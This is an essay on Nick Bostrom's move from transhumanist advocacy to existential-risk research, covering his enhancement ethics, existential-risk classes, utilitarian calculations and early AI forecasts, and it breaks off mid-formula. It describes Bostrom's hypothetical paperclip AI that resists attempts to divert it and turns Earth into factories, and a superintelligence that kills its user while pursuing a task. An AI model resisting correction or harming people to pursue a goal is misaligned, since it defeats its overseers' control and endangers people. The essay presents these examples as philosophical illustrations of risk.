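# Nick Bostrom's move from transhumanist advocacy to existential-risk scholarship

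## What did Bostrom do and argue as a transhumanist?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He is known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that greatly outperform the best human minds, and for his work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the late 1990s, as a graduate student, he was organising a movement for transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits.

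Bostrom's training was unusually broad. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence from Gothenburg, a master's in philosophy and physics from Stockholm, a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, completed in 2000. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), he emailed and met other transhumanists in his spare time.

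### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Many of those people had found each other through the Extropians. Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, coining "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) suggests that the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences, because many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom later hired at Oxford. In 1996, Bostrom sent the list an email on race and intelligence that contained a racial slur. He apologised for the email in 2023.

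The Extropians leaned strongly libertarian, and some critics thought their gatherings cultish. Bostrom wanted something broader and more respectable. He worked with David Pearce, a British utilitarian who argues for abolishing suffering in people and animals by redesigning the biology that produces it. In Lomeña's *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (2007), the two recall that Bostrom had emailed Pearce some objections to his manifesto, and that Pearce assumed Bostrom was an eminent professor until they met and he turned out to be a graduate student.

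On 2 February 1998 Bostrom posted *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*. In its mission statement, the new association (WTA) gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to publicise the risks of the coming technologies as well as their benefits. (Bostrom's CV dates the founding to 1997, but the announcement gives 1998.) Looking back in 2005, he said the association was also meant to welcome transhumanists of every political party.

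The WTA therefore sought academic standing from the start. It published a *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom edited. In October, Bostrom (1998) reported in *WTA Update 2* that the association had 275 members, up from 120 at the end of May. He also reported a first conference and plans for an anthology, which he hoped a major university press would publish. He wrote that the movement needed to become "utterly mainstream" and advised academic members to mention the word "transhumanism" often in coffee rooms.

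The transhumanist movement wanted members from every political party, so it needed an agreed text. Bostrom posted the first Transhumanist Declaration on 8 April 1998, and in the accompanying message, *Transhumanist Declaration*, he tried out definitions of transhumanism to use in conversation. He had been telling people that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our limits. After reading Sandberg's version, he proposed a longer one that added a prediction. It said that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that using rational methods to escape our biological limits is a good thing. The Declaration has since been revised, and the March 2009 version sets out the prospect of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings and involuntary suffering. It also supports wide personal choice over enhancement and extends moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals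 and any future artificial minds.

The longer founding document was the Transhumanist FAQ. In *FAQ: General questions*, a post of 14 July, Bostrom (1998) set out headings and asked others for one-liners and full answers that everyone could cut and paste. More than fifty people commented on drafts. By 21 February 1999, in *Re: The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom (1999) was settling who deserved credit for what, and he offered to insert a line crediting More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.

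Bostrom revised the text thoroughly over the next few years. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, version 2.1 (Bostrom, 2003), defines transhumanism in two ways. The first is as a movement that holds it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by making technologies that counter ageing and increase human capacities widely available. The second is as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. The FAQ defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that it no longer counts as unambiguously human. Its answers cover topics such as stem cells, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), inequality, eugenics and the boredom of living forever, with some pages on catastrophic danger.

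Bostrom's transhumanist arguments rested on a forecast that he named the Technology Postulate in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998). It held that several changes as profound as superintelligent machines, vastly longer lives or copying minds into computers would become feasible within about seventy years. He called it a falsifiable hypothesis. If it is false, most of transhumanist ethics loses its urgency, though much of it would still apply to gene therapy and memory drugs.

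The WTA was loosely organized for its first three years, until Bostrom, then lecturing at Yale, met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker in 2001. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit and built up local chapters. Pearce dates its explosive growth from Hughes's arrival. By 2005 it had roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries; Edge's *Nick Bostrom*, an undated profile from his years at FHI, puts membership at about 4,400. In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, according to Urbanomic's *Nick Bostrom*.

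Bostrom's CV does not list when he left either organisation. The closest evidence is the December 2007 interview with Lomeña, in which he says that he now mainly does research and runs FHI, helps transhumanist organisations "on occasion", and is "at heart a thinker, not an activist". He was describing how he divided his time, and could have formally left either organisation before or after the interview.

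Bostrom published his most careful arguments for human enhancement (the use of medicine or technology to raise capacities above the normal range) in academic journals in 2005 and 2006. This was after the WTA's early years, just as FHI was starting up.

### Ageing and the dragon

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in April 2005, Bostrom imagines a dragon that demands a daily tribute of human beings, ten thousand at first and eventually a hundred thousand. The victims are always the old. Orators find meaning in the arrangement, the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and managing the tribute takes up a seventh of the economy. When engineers propose a missile, the court is preoccupied with a tiger and then with rattlesnakes. At a public hearing, a small boy who wants his grandmother back wins support for the missile. Twelve years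 later it kills the dragon, and the king first thinks that they could have done it years sooner.

Bostrom argues that the people in the story have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that our situation with ageing is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, or alike in every morally relevant respect. It follows, he says, that we have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. The goal is a longer span of health, since he thinks extra years of decrepitude would be pointless, and he calls for a large public research programme on ageing itself in place of a budget spent almost entirely on care and individual diseases. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day, the same number the dragon demands by the end of the story. By his reckoning, if a cure came a year late, more people would die in that year than live in Canada.

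The story also includes a case for delay. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist asks to fire at once, which would save 700,000 people. The king refuses because a miss would set the project back four years. At the rate the dragon kills, four more years would mean about 146 million deaths, so the extra week of checks would save lives overall if it cut the chance of a miss by half a percentage point.

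Almost nobody will dispute the first premise, but Leon Kass's view of mortality challenges the second. Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, held that mortality gives a life its shape and seriousness, and that a life without end would turn tedious. If he is right, ageing differs crucially from the dragon, because the dragon only takes lives, whereas a limit on our days is part of what makes them worth having. In his 2003 essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, which the fable cites in a footnote, Kass traced the deepest public unease about biotechnology to this pursuit of perfection in body and mind.

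Bostrom's answer in the fable is mostly satire. The king's adviser on morality declares that finitude is a blessing for every individual, "whether he knows it or not", and Bostrom says in the moral that he took such phrases almost verbatim from living writers. This sentence is Kass's with one word removed, as the quotation in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (Levin, 2024) shows. Satire does not refute Kass, but Bostrom replies more seriously in the FAQ. There he argues that someone who grows bored after centuries might find new interests by becoming more intelligent, and that anyone who has had enough can stop, an option that the victims of ageing do not have.

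Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, objects to both camps. Following Kant, she argues that people can conceive of their own existence only as finite in time, so nobody can compare an ageless life with an ordinary one and rank it higher. For individual choices, she draws on L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which a person cannot judge beforehand because it changes the person judging. She thinks Kass's confidence is no better justified than the transhumanists'. Her objection applies to perpetual youth, but it has less force against the fable's main goal, that people "remain healthy, vigorous, and productive" at ages when they would now be dead. Most people can picture ten more years of good health well enough to want them.

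### Dignity and equality

More broadly, Kass complained that mastery over human nature would dehumanise us, and he thought that revulsion at some technologies, though not an argument by itself, deserved respect as a sign of wisdom. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist and member of the same council, feared oppression more than loss of meaning. As Bostrom reports it, Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy depends on equal dignity and rights, which rest on something all humans share. Fukuyama leaves this undefined and calls it "Factor X". He argued that enhancement could destroy Factor X, and equality with it. In 2004 he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

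Bostrom replied to both men in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", a 2005 article in the journal *Bioethics*. He separates two worries that critics often conflate, that being posthuman would itself be degrading and that posthumans would threaten everyone else. He answers the first by pointing out that cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too. We already refuse some of what nature gives us, so we cannot decide whether to keep a trait just by knowing that it is natural. He then distinguishes dignity as moral status, which entitles a person to equal respect, from dignity as a quality of worth or excellence, which some people have more of than others. He argues that enhancement does not remove moral status, and that a being with greater self-command or compassion might have more of the excellence. He adds that what we are depends on our tools and institutions as much as on our genes, and that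 modern people are already strange by a hunter-gatherer's standards. He concludes that we can recognise dignity in humans and posthumans alike.

Bostrom also conceded a point to Kass, acknowledging in a September 2001 postscript to *What is Transhumanism?* that part of the public's fear reflects a "legitimate concern" that we could lose things we value most by pursuing improvements.

Bostrom answered Fukuyama's charge about equality in *Foreign Policy* in 2004. He argued that the charge assumes there is a single human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He rejected all three assumptions. The human gene pool is always changing. Animals matter morally to some degree without any human essence, and a conscious, morally responsible visitor from another planet would plainly have a moral claim on us. A person who altered her own biology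 would keep her rights for the same reason.

This is a strong philosophical reply, since it shows that equal rights need no Factor X. But it does not answer a cruder form of the worry. In 2002 the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery, and that ordinary people might strike first. They argued that the law should therefore treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. An argument about who deserves rights cannot settle a forecast about how groups will behave. Bostrom agreed that killing or enslaving either group would be an atrocity, but he denied that gene therapy for health, memory or long life was likely to lead to either.

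Bostrom addressed unequal access before Fukuyama's attack. The *FAQ* of 2003 admits that at first only the wealthy may be able to afford enhancements, which could make them smarter and richer still. It predicts that prices will fall, as they did for vaccines and computers, and recommends progressive taxation and public funding of genetic enhancements over a ban. It also says society should encourage enhancements that are good in themselves, such as health or clear thinking, and play down merely positional ones, such as height, which benefit one person only at the expense of rivals. The *FAQ* condemns the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century and leaves reproductive choices to parents, except where a modification would clearly harm the child. Much of this depends on governments being willing to redistribute wealth, and the *FAQ* gives no particular reason to expect that they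 will be.

### The reversal test

Bostrom suspected that many judgments against enhancement came from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are. He and Toby Ord, a philosopher who later worked with him at FHI, devised a test for this bias in "The Reversal Test: Eliminating Status Quo Bias in Bioethics" (*Ethics*, 2006).

Take average intelligence. Suppose that a safe treatment would raise it a little, and a critic says that the consequences would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord then ask about the opposite change: would it be good to lower average intelligence a little? A critic who says yes is consistent, but would have to welcome lead in the drinking water. Nearly everyone says no. In that case the critic believes that a step in either direction makes things worse. If V(x) is the overall value of a society with average intelligence x, and x₀ is the present average, the critic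 holds that for a small change d

V(x₀ + d) < V(x₀) and V(x₀ − d) < V(x₀),

which makes the present average a peak. Why should it be? Intelligence might have settled at many other levels, and it would be a striking coincidence if evolution, diet and schooling had happened to stop at the best one nearby. So the critic owes an explanation of why the peak lies here. Without one, we have grounds to suspect bias. The test shifts the burden of proof; it does not show that raising intelligence would be good.

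Bostrom and Ord dispute the obvious argument from evolution, that natural selection may have had long enough to find the right setting for the human brain. They argue that selection favors reproduction, which is not the same as a good life, and that it shaped the brain under conditions that no longer hold. Larger brains made birth more dangerous and needed more food, and modern medicine and farming have eased both constraints.

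A critic can also object that the present level of intelligence is nothing special but that changing it would be costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and will slightly dull everyone's mind. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear by itself, so everyone will end up cleverer than before the accident. If adding fresh poison to keep intelligence where it is seems absurd, then the objection was not to the higher level itself. The objection about the cost of change also fails, because keeping intelligence the same would now require an intervention.

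Bostrom told Lomeña in 2007 that the paper was an example of how to diagnose and remove a bias that distorts judgement on many enhancement questions. The reversal test works best on traits that vary by degree and against critics who argue from consequences. Kass is not quite that sort of critic, because he could grant that the present average is nothing special and still object to the ambition to redesign ourselves, which the test does not address.

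## How much of his work on existential risk and AI came before the institute?

Bostrom published the core of his work on existential risk and AI before 2005. By the end of 2003 he had defined existential risk, argued that utilitarians should put it ahead of almost everything else, and described an AI that destroys the world by making paperclips. He was a leading transhumanist throughout this period, and he treated these dangers as a concern for transhumanists.

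In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) says that coming technologies could cause human extinction. His first example is molecular nanotechnology, a hoped-for way of building things atom by atom. Tiny robots that copy themselves might escape and consume the biosphere, although he thinks fairly simple safeguards could make this extremely unlikely. He worries more that someone will design them as weapons. A destructive robot may be easier to build than a defence against it, and until the defence exists, a terrorist group or even one person could end life on Earth. He also discusses biological weapons, asking what would have happened if HIV had been as contagious as a cold and noting that researchers built a working polio virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002.

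Bostrom thought the AI of the time was harmless, but warned that a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare could kill everyone. One that served only its owners might leave people alive but waste most of humanity's potential, which he also counted as an existential risk. He thought it too optimistic to assign less than a 20% overall chance to an existential disaster before humans become posthuman.

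Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that scientists should give up the most dangerous research. Bostrom sided with critics who replied that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and would also hold back protective technologies. He preferred "differential technological development", slowing harmful technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines. These passages cite his 2002 paper on existential risk, so they are better evidence of how he fitted the dangers into transhumanism than of when he first addressed them.

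Bostrom's transhumanism and his concern with existential risk fit together most closely in *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), which he had in manuscript by 2001. The essay names one core value, the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, and three conditions for realising it: global security, technological progress and wide access. He calls security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", because if we go extinct nobody will become posthuman. But he also wants the technology soon, because about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to use it. In the FAQ, he estimates that a week's delay in extending life would mean a million more deaths. The essay does not work out how much delay a given amount of safety would justify.

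### The definition and its four classes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk." Bostrom had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, and he asked for comments on the draft in Foresight's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The paper appeared in the WTA's journal, by then called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

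Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity, or how badly each person would suffer (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. A thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover.

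Bostrom names four classes of existential risk, partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is sudden extinction, and he tentatively ranks the deliberate release of self-copying nanorobots first among the possible causes. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, perhaps because a world government uses surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress permanently. A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. For example, a single human mind copied into a computer might make itself vastly more intelligent, take power and prevent anyone else from doing the same.

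In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but the things we value gradually and irreversibly disappear from it. Bostrom's main example is evolution among digital minds, which could reproduce almost instantly. Minds that spent resources on play or anything else unproductive might lose out to those that did not, until nothing we care about remained.

Three of these definitions depend on a posthuman future. Humanity never reaches it in a crunch, reaches a poor version in a shriek, and loses what was good about it in a whimper. Only the definition of a bang would mean the same to someone with no interest in becoming posthuman. Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of the enhanced beings that the FAQ describes, so under his definitions a peaceful and prosperous world would be an existential disaster if it could never get beyond the human stage. Kass, who thought mortality gives a life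 its shape, might call the same world a success.

Bostrom also uses the definition to defend technology. He argues that we should not blame technology for creating existential risks, because without it we would be certain to suffer a crunch. This argument will not persuade anyone who denies that remaining human is a disaster, though they could still want technology for other purposes, such as deflecting asteroids.

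Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he described this as an estimate for the present century, although the original sentence gives no time frame. He also acknowledged there that people who think the threats are severe may be more likely to write about them, which would make published estimates too gloomy.

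The 2002 paper ends with a rule of thumb called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom took this rule further than transhumanism's strong libertarian roots would suggest. He thought other states would have a responsibility to use force against a country that could not be persuaded to accept controls on a technology that would probably destroy the biosphere.

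### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced all four classes with new ones that refer to technological maturity. This is a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible.

| 2002 class | Outcome | 2013 class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Sudden extinction | Human extinction | Extinction before technological maturity |
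| Crunch | Human life continues but never becomes posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | A very narrow form of posthumanity | Flawed realization | Maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed form |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination | Maturity with good prospects, then permanent ruin |

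The classes do not match exactly. Bostrom moved the evolutionary whimper into flawed realization because he now attributed it to a fault in how humanity had reached maturity. Subsequent ruination then covered mainly threats from outside enemies, such as hostile aliens.

The new term, "technological maturity", is less transhumanist than "posthumanity" because it describes what a civilisation can do rather than what people have become. Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilisation need not use every technology available to it, so people who could enhance themselves and chose not to would escape permanent stagnation. Their future might still be flawed, but that would be a separate value judgement, and he expects disagreement about judgements that involve changing human nature. He also argues that we should keep our options open until we are wiser, because we may be badly confused about what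 is valuable. Sceptics of enhancement can accept this reason for caution.

Much of the substance survived, however. Bostrom describes a mature civilisation as one that could redesign human biology and create digital minds, and he counts a contented society that never gained such powers as an existential catastrophe. He writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". So he had made the concept easier for outsiders to accept without giving up the view that humanity should be able to change its nature.

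A less obvious change concerns the people now alive. In 2002 Bostrom observed that if a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away could be a "shriek", because almost all of them would be dead by then. He left that question open. In 2013 he called a delay of several million years "brief". He also changed maxipok from a rule for acting out of concern for humankind to a rule for acting out of "impersonal" concern. The reasoning behind both changes dates from 2003, before FHI existed.

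### How much delay is safety worth?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, each star might power computers running at 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The number of simulated minds that could live there at once is therefore

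10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means roughly 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom gives a smaller figure for readers who doubt that people could exist in computers. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological humans, the region would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

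This looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. But on the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people, Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed. A delay removes a small slice of the future, while an existential disaster removes nearly all of it. He reports that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability of reaching this future, T the number of years it lasts, and v its value per year, which we can treat as constant. A safer path adds 0.01 to p but starts d years late. It is better when

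(p + 0.01) × v × (T − d) > p × v × T,

which means that d must be less than 0.01T ÷ (p + 0.01). Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the acceptable delay is always at least 0.01T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if T is just one billion, 0.01T is 10 million years.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian. Later writers have tended to remember this conclusion but forget his starting point, the losses caused by delay. The online entry *Astronomical waste* explains that they usually apply its title phrase to the losses from extinction, although Bostrom's subtitle referred to delay.

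The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by what it does for people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars colonised, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom considers that a very large disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

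He then argues that some living people might see it. Medicine might learn to reverse ageing, or superintelligence might arrive within their lifetimes, and technological forecasts have been too unreliable to justify putting the chance below about 1%. How much those people would gain is uncertain. Bill Gates does not seem to be vastly happier than many people with much less money. But future technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it is not clear that these would bring sharply diminishing returns. If they did not, even a 1% chance of billions of years of excellent life would be worth an enormous amount to someone alive today.

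On these assumptions, someone who holds the person-affecting view wants both humanity and the people now alive to survive, and these aims can conflict. She should therefore put more weight on speed, and balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a global catastrophe. Bostrom does not say in the paper which moral view he holds. He returned to the question of speed in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. By 2003 he had published both the person-affecting argument, which fits the transhumanist hurry to defeat ageing, and the impersonal one, which fits the later priority on existential risk.

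One objection to calculations like these is that their conclusions depend too heavily on tiny probabilities. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom conservatively estimates that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a project certain to save a million. Few people would give up the certain million for that chance, and nobody can measure an effect so small or even be sure that it is positive. The person-affecting argument has a similar weakness because it depends on a small chance of an astronomical benefit. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics.

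The best reply is that the danger itself is not tiny by Bostrom's estimates. In 2013 he called figures of 10–20% for the century fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though he stressed that they were subjective. If they are even roughly right, a government can justify work on pandemics or nuclear weapons without multiplying by 10¹⁶. Bostrom also points to reasons that don't need this multiplication, such as Robert Adams's view that we owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. The reply is weaker for a single donor, whose own effect on the risk may be minute. It also supports treating existential risk as an important priority, which is a more modest claim than giving it all four top places.

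### The early work on superintelligence

Bostrom's interest in AI predated his papers on existential risk. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which he first wrote in 1997, set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His definition of superintelligence required wisdom and social skills as well as scientific ability.

He first estimated how much computing power hardware would need to match the human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry some 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits for each signal. This gave an upper bound of around 10¹⁷ operations a second. His lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with computer programs that do a similar job and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in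 December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

For software, he proposed copying the brain's basic learning methods. Evidence that the cortex is flexible encouraged him. In newborn ferrets, for example, the part that normally handles sound had learned to process vision. This suggested that engineers might need to understand only a few general principles, and he offered a "wild guess" of fifteen years. He expected superintelligence soon after AI reached human level, because AIs would help build better AIs and could copy skills directly from one another.

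Bostrom added four postscripts to the forecast. In October 1998 and August 2000 he reported that hardware was on schedule or ahead of it. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, as the forecast had predicted, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In March 2008 he explained that outlining a case for superintelligence by 2033 had not meant that he thought it likely, and he put the probability below 50%.

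Bostrom was wrong to doubt that backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through its connections, would work well in large networks. Today's leading AI systems learn that way. His predicted date looks better. METR, a group that tests AI systems, has found that the length of task AI can complete doubles in a matter of months, though it measures this largely on software tasks, so its results are weak evidence of general wisdom or social skills. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within the decade. If something like that happens, Bostrom's 1998 argument will have been a better forecast than the odds he gave in 2008.

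In the 1998 paper, Bostrom already wrote that people disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligent machines would never harm humans, and he predicted that developers would probably build them with or without a guarantee. In *Existential Risks* he described how the programming might go wrong. In his example, a superintelligence is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

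The better-known version appeared in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where Bostrom called superintelligence the most important invention ever made. He imagined an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself to make more, resists attempts to divert it, and converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The point, as Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* explains, is that an AI need not have human-like motives. The machine does not hate anyone, and its intelligence does not make its goal more sensible. Bostrom used the example again in *Superintelligence*.

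In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He argued that we would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help with other risks, for example by speeding up defences against nanotechnological weapons. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make AI safer unless it allowed people to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers. In his tentative ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind nanotechnological weapons, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off.

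## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute turn from enhancement to AI?

FHI spent its first years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2011 it was turning to AI, a danger Bostrom had been writing about since 1998. He directed the institute throughout, and most of the evidence about why it shifted its focus comes from people who worked for him.

### A three-year project

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned forecaster and philanthropist. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, learned through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research on the future. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI.

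FHI staff tell a more appealing but second-hand story, in which Bostrom met Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so he cannot confirm the story.

The first grant could fund a few people for three years. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), Martin's new school at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, followed by £1.2 million through a technology programme up to 2014. The Oxford Martin School says in *The Future of Humanity Institute* that its direct funding ended in 2012, presumably because it does not count the technology programme.

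On its first website, in October 2005, FHI promised to study how technology may "change human beings and transform the human condition", words a transhumanist association could have used. Two years later it had dropped the phrase about changing human beings, and by October 2008 it had also dropped the one about the human condition, leaving only "big picture questions for humanity". Sandberg, who collected these statements, thinks FHI's goals stayed fairly constant despite the changes in wording. Website copy is weak evidence of anyone's priorities, but the 2008 wording suited AI as well as enhancement.

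### Enhancement and catastrophe side by side

The early institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and one of them was Sandberg. Their first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, worked on the part about cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory and attention.

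The reversal test dates from these years, as does a more cautious method that Bostrom and Sandberg proposed in a 2009 paper. For any enhancement, they suggested asking why, if it is such a good idea, we have not already evolved that way. They accepted the two answers that Bostrom and Ord had already given for intelligence: conditions have changed, and what helps us reproduce can differ from what makes a good life. They added a third, that evolution may have had no path to the trait. If none of these applies, the trait as it now exists may have a use that nobody has noticed, and we should be wary of changing it.

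The institute also studied disasters. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Its topics included asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. FHI held a conference on the same subject that year, which Sandberg regards as a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. AI was one of several topics. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whom Bostrom knew from the Extropian list.

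A third project, whole brain emulation, involved both enhancement and AI. Emulation would copy the working structure of a brain into software. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the next year. For a transhumanist, emulation might offer an escape from biological death, but it was also a possible way to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

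### The change of course

Sandberg says the enhancement work wound down around 2010. By then Bostrom had been working for a year on a general book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI was becoming unmanageable. He found the problem of self-improving machines deeper than he had expected, and the chapter became a separate book.

In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke at the conference. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

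Ough links the change to the recovery of AI research in the early 2010s after a slump. This is only a small part of the explanation, because Bostrom had already been writing *Superintelligence* for three years when the modern boom in machine learning took off in 2012. That year, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The boom did help the book find readers.

Sandberg attributes the turn mainly to priorities. He writes that around 2010, enhancement looked likely to have only a minor impact over the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes. This fits *Astronomical Waste*, which Bostrom published before the institute existed. Anyone who accepted the paper's impersonal argument should already have put existential risk first, so it is puzzling that FHI started with enhancement at all.

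Grants explain part of the turn. Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and that they felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise. The timing supports him, since ENHANCE ended in 2008 and the enhancement work was winding down two years later. But grants cannot explain all of the early interest in enhancement. Bostrom published the dragon fable and his defence of posthuman dignity before ENHANCE began, and Sandberg calls enhancement a natural fit for the institute.

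Sandberg also says that the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. That is plausible, since Kass and Bostrom argued from such different premises that another paper from either side was unlikely to persuade the other. Academic and public interest was still strong, so a philosopher who simply enjoyed the subject had no reason to stop. But FHI's researchers tried to choose topics by how much difference their own work would make, and for them the stalemate was a reason to move on. Like Sandberg's other reasons, it was not an objection to enhancement itself.

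He was an insider who came to FHI in January 2006, stayed until it closed, and had known Bostrom through the Extropians. He was also writing after ChatGPT had made AI look like the obvious choice, so he could easily have remembered a gradual drift as a plan. He admits some bias in his history. It is more credible, though, because he describes the AI book as something of an accident, and because he went on studying enhancement himself and so had less reason than Bostrom to justify the turn.

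### Enhancement as a route to greater intelligence

Enhancement kept a place in the new programme as one way of producing better minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, asked how much intelligence parents could add by choosing among embryos created through IVF. Siblings inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so some embryos have better genetic prospects than others. Shulman and Bostrom took the standard deviation of this variation within a family to be about 7.5 IQ points. If parents pick the best of n embryos, the average gain over a random choice is

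gain = 7.5 × e(n),

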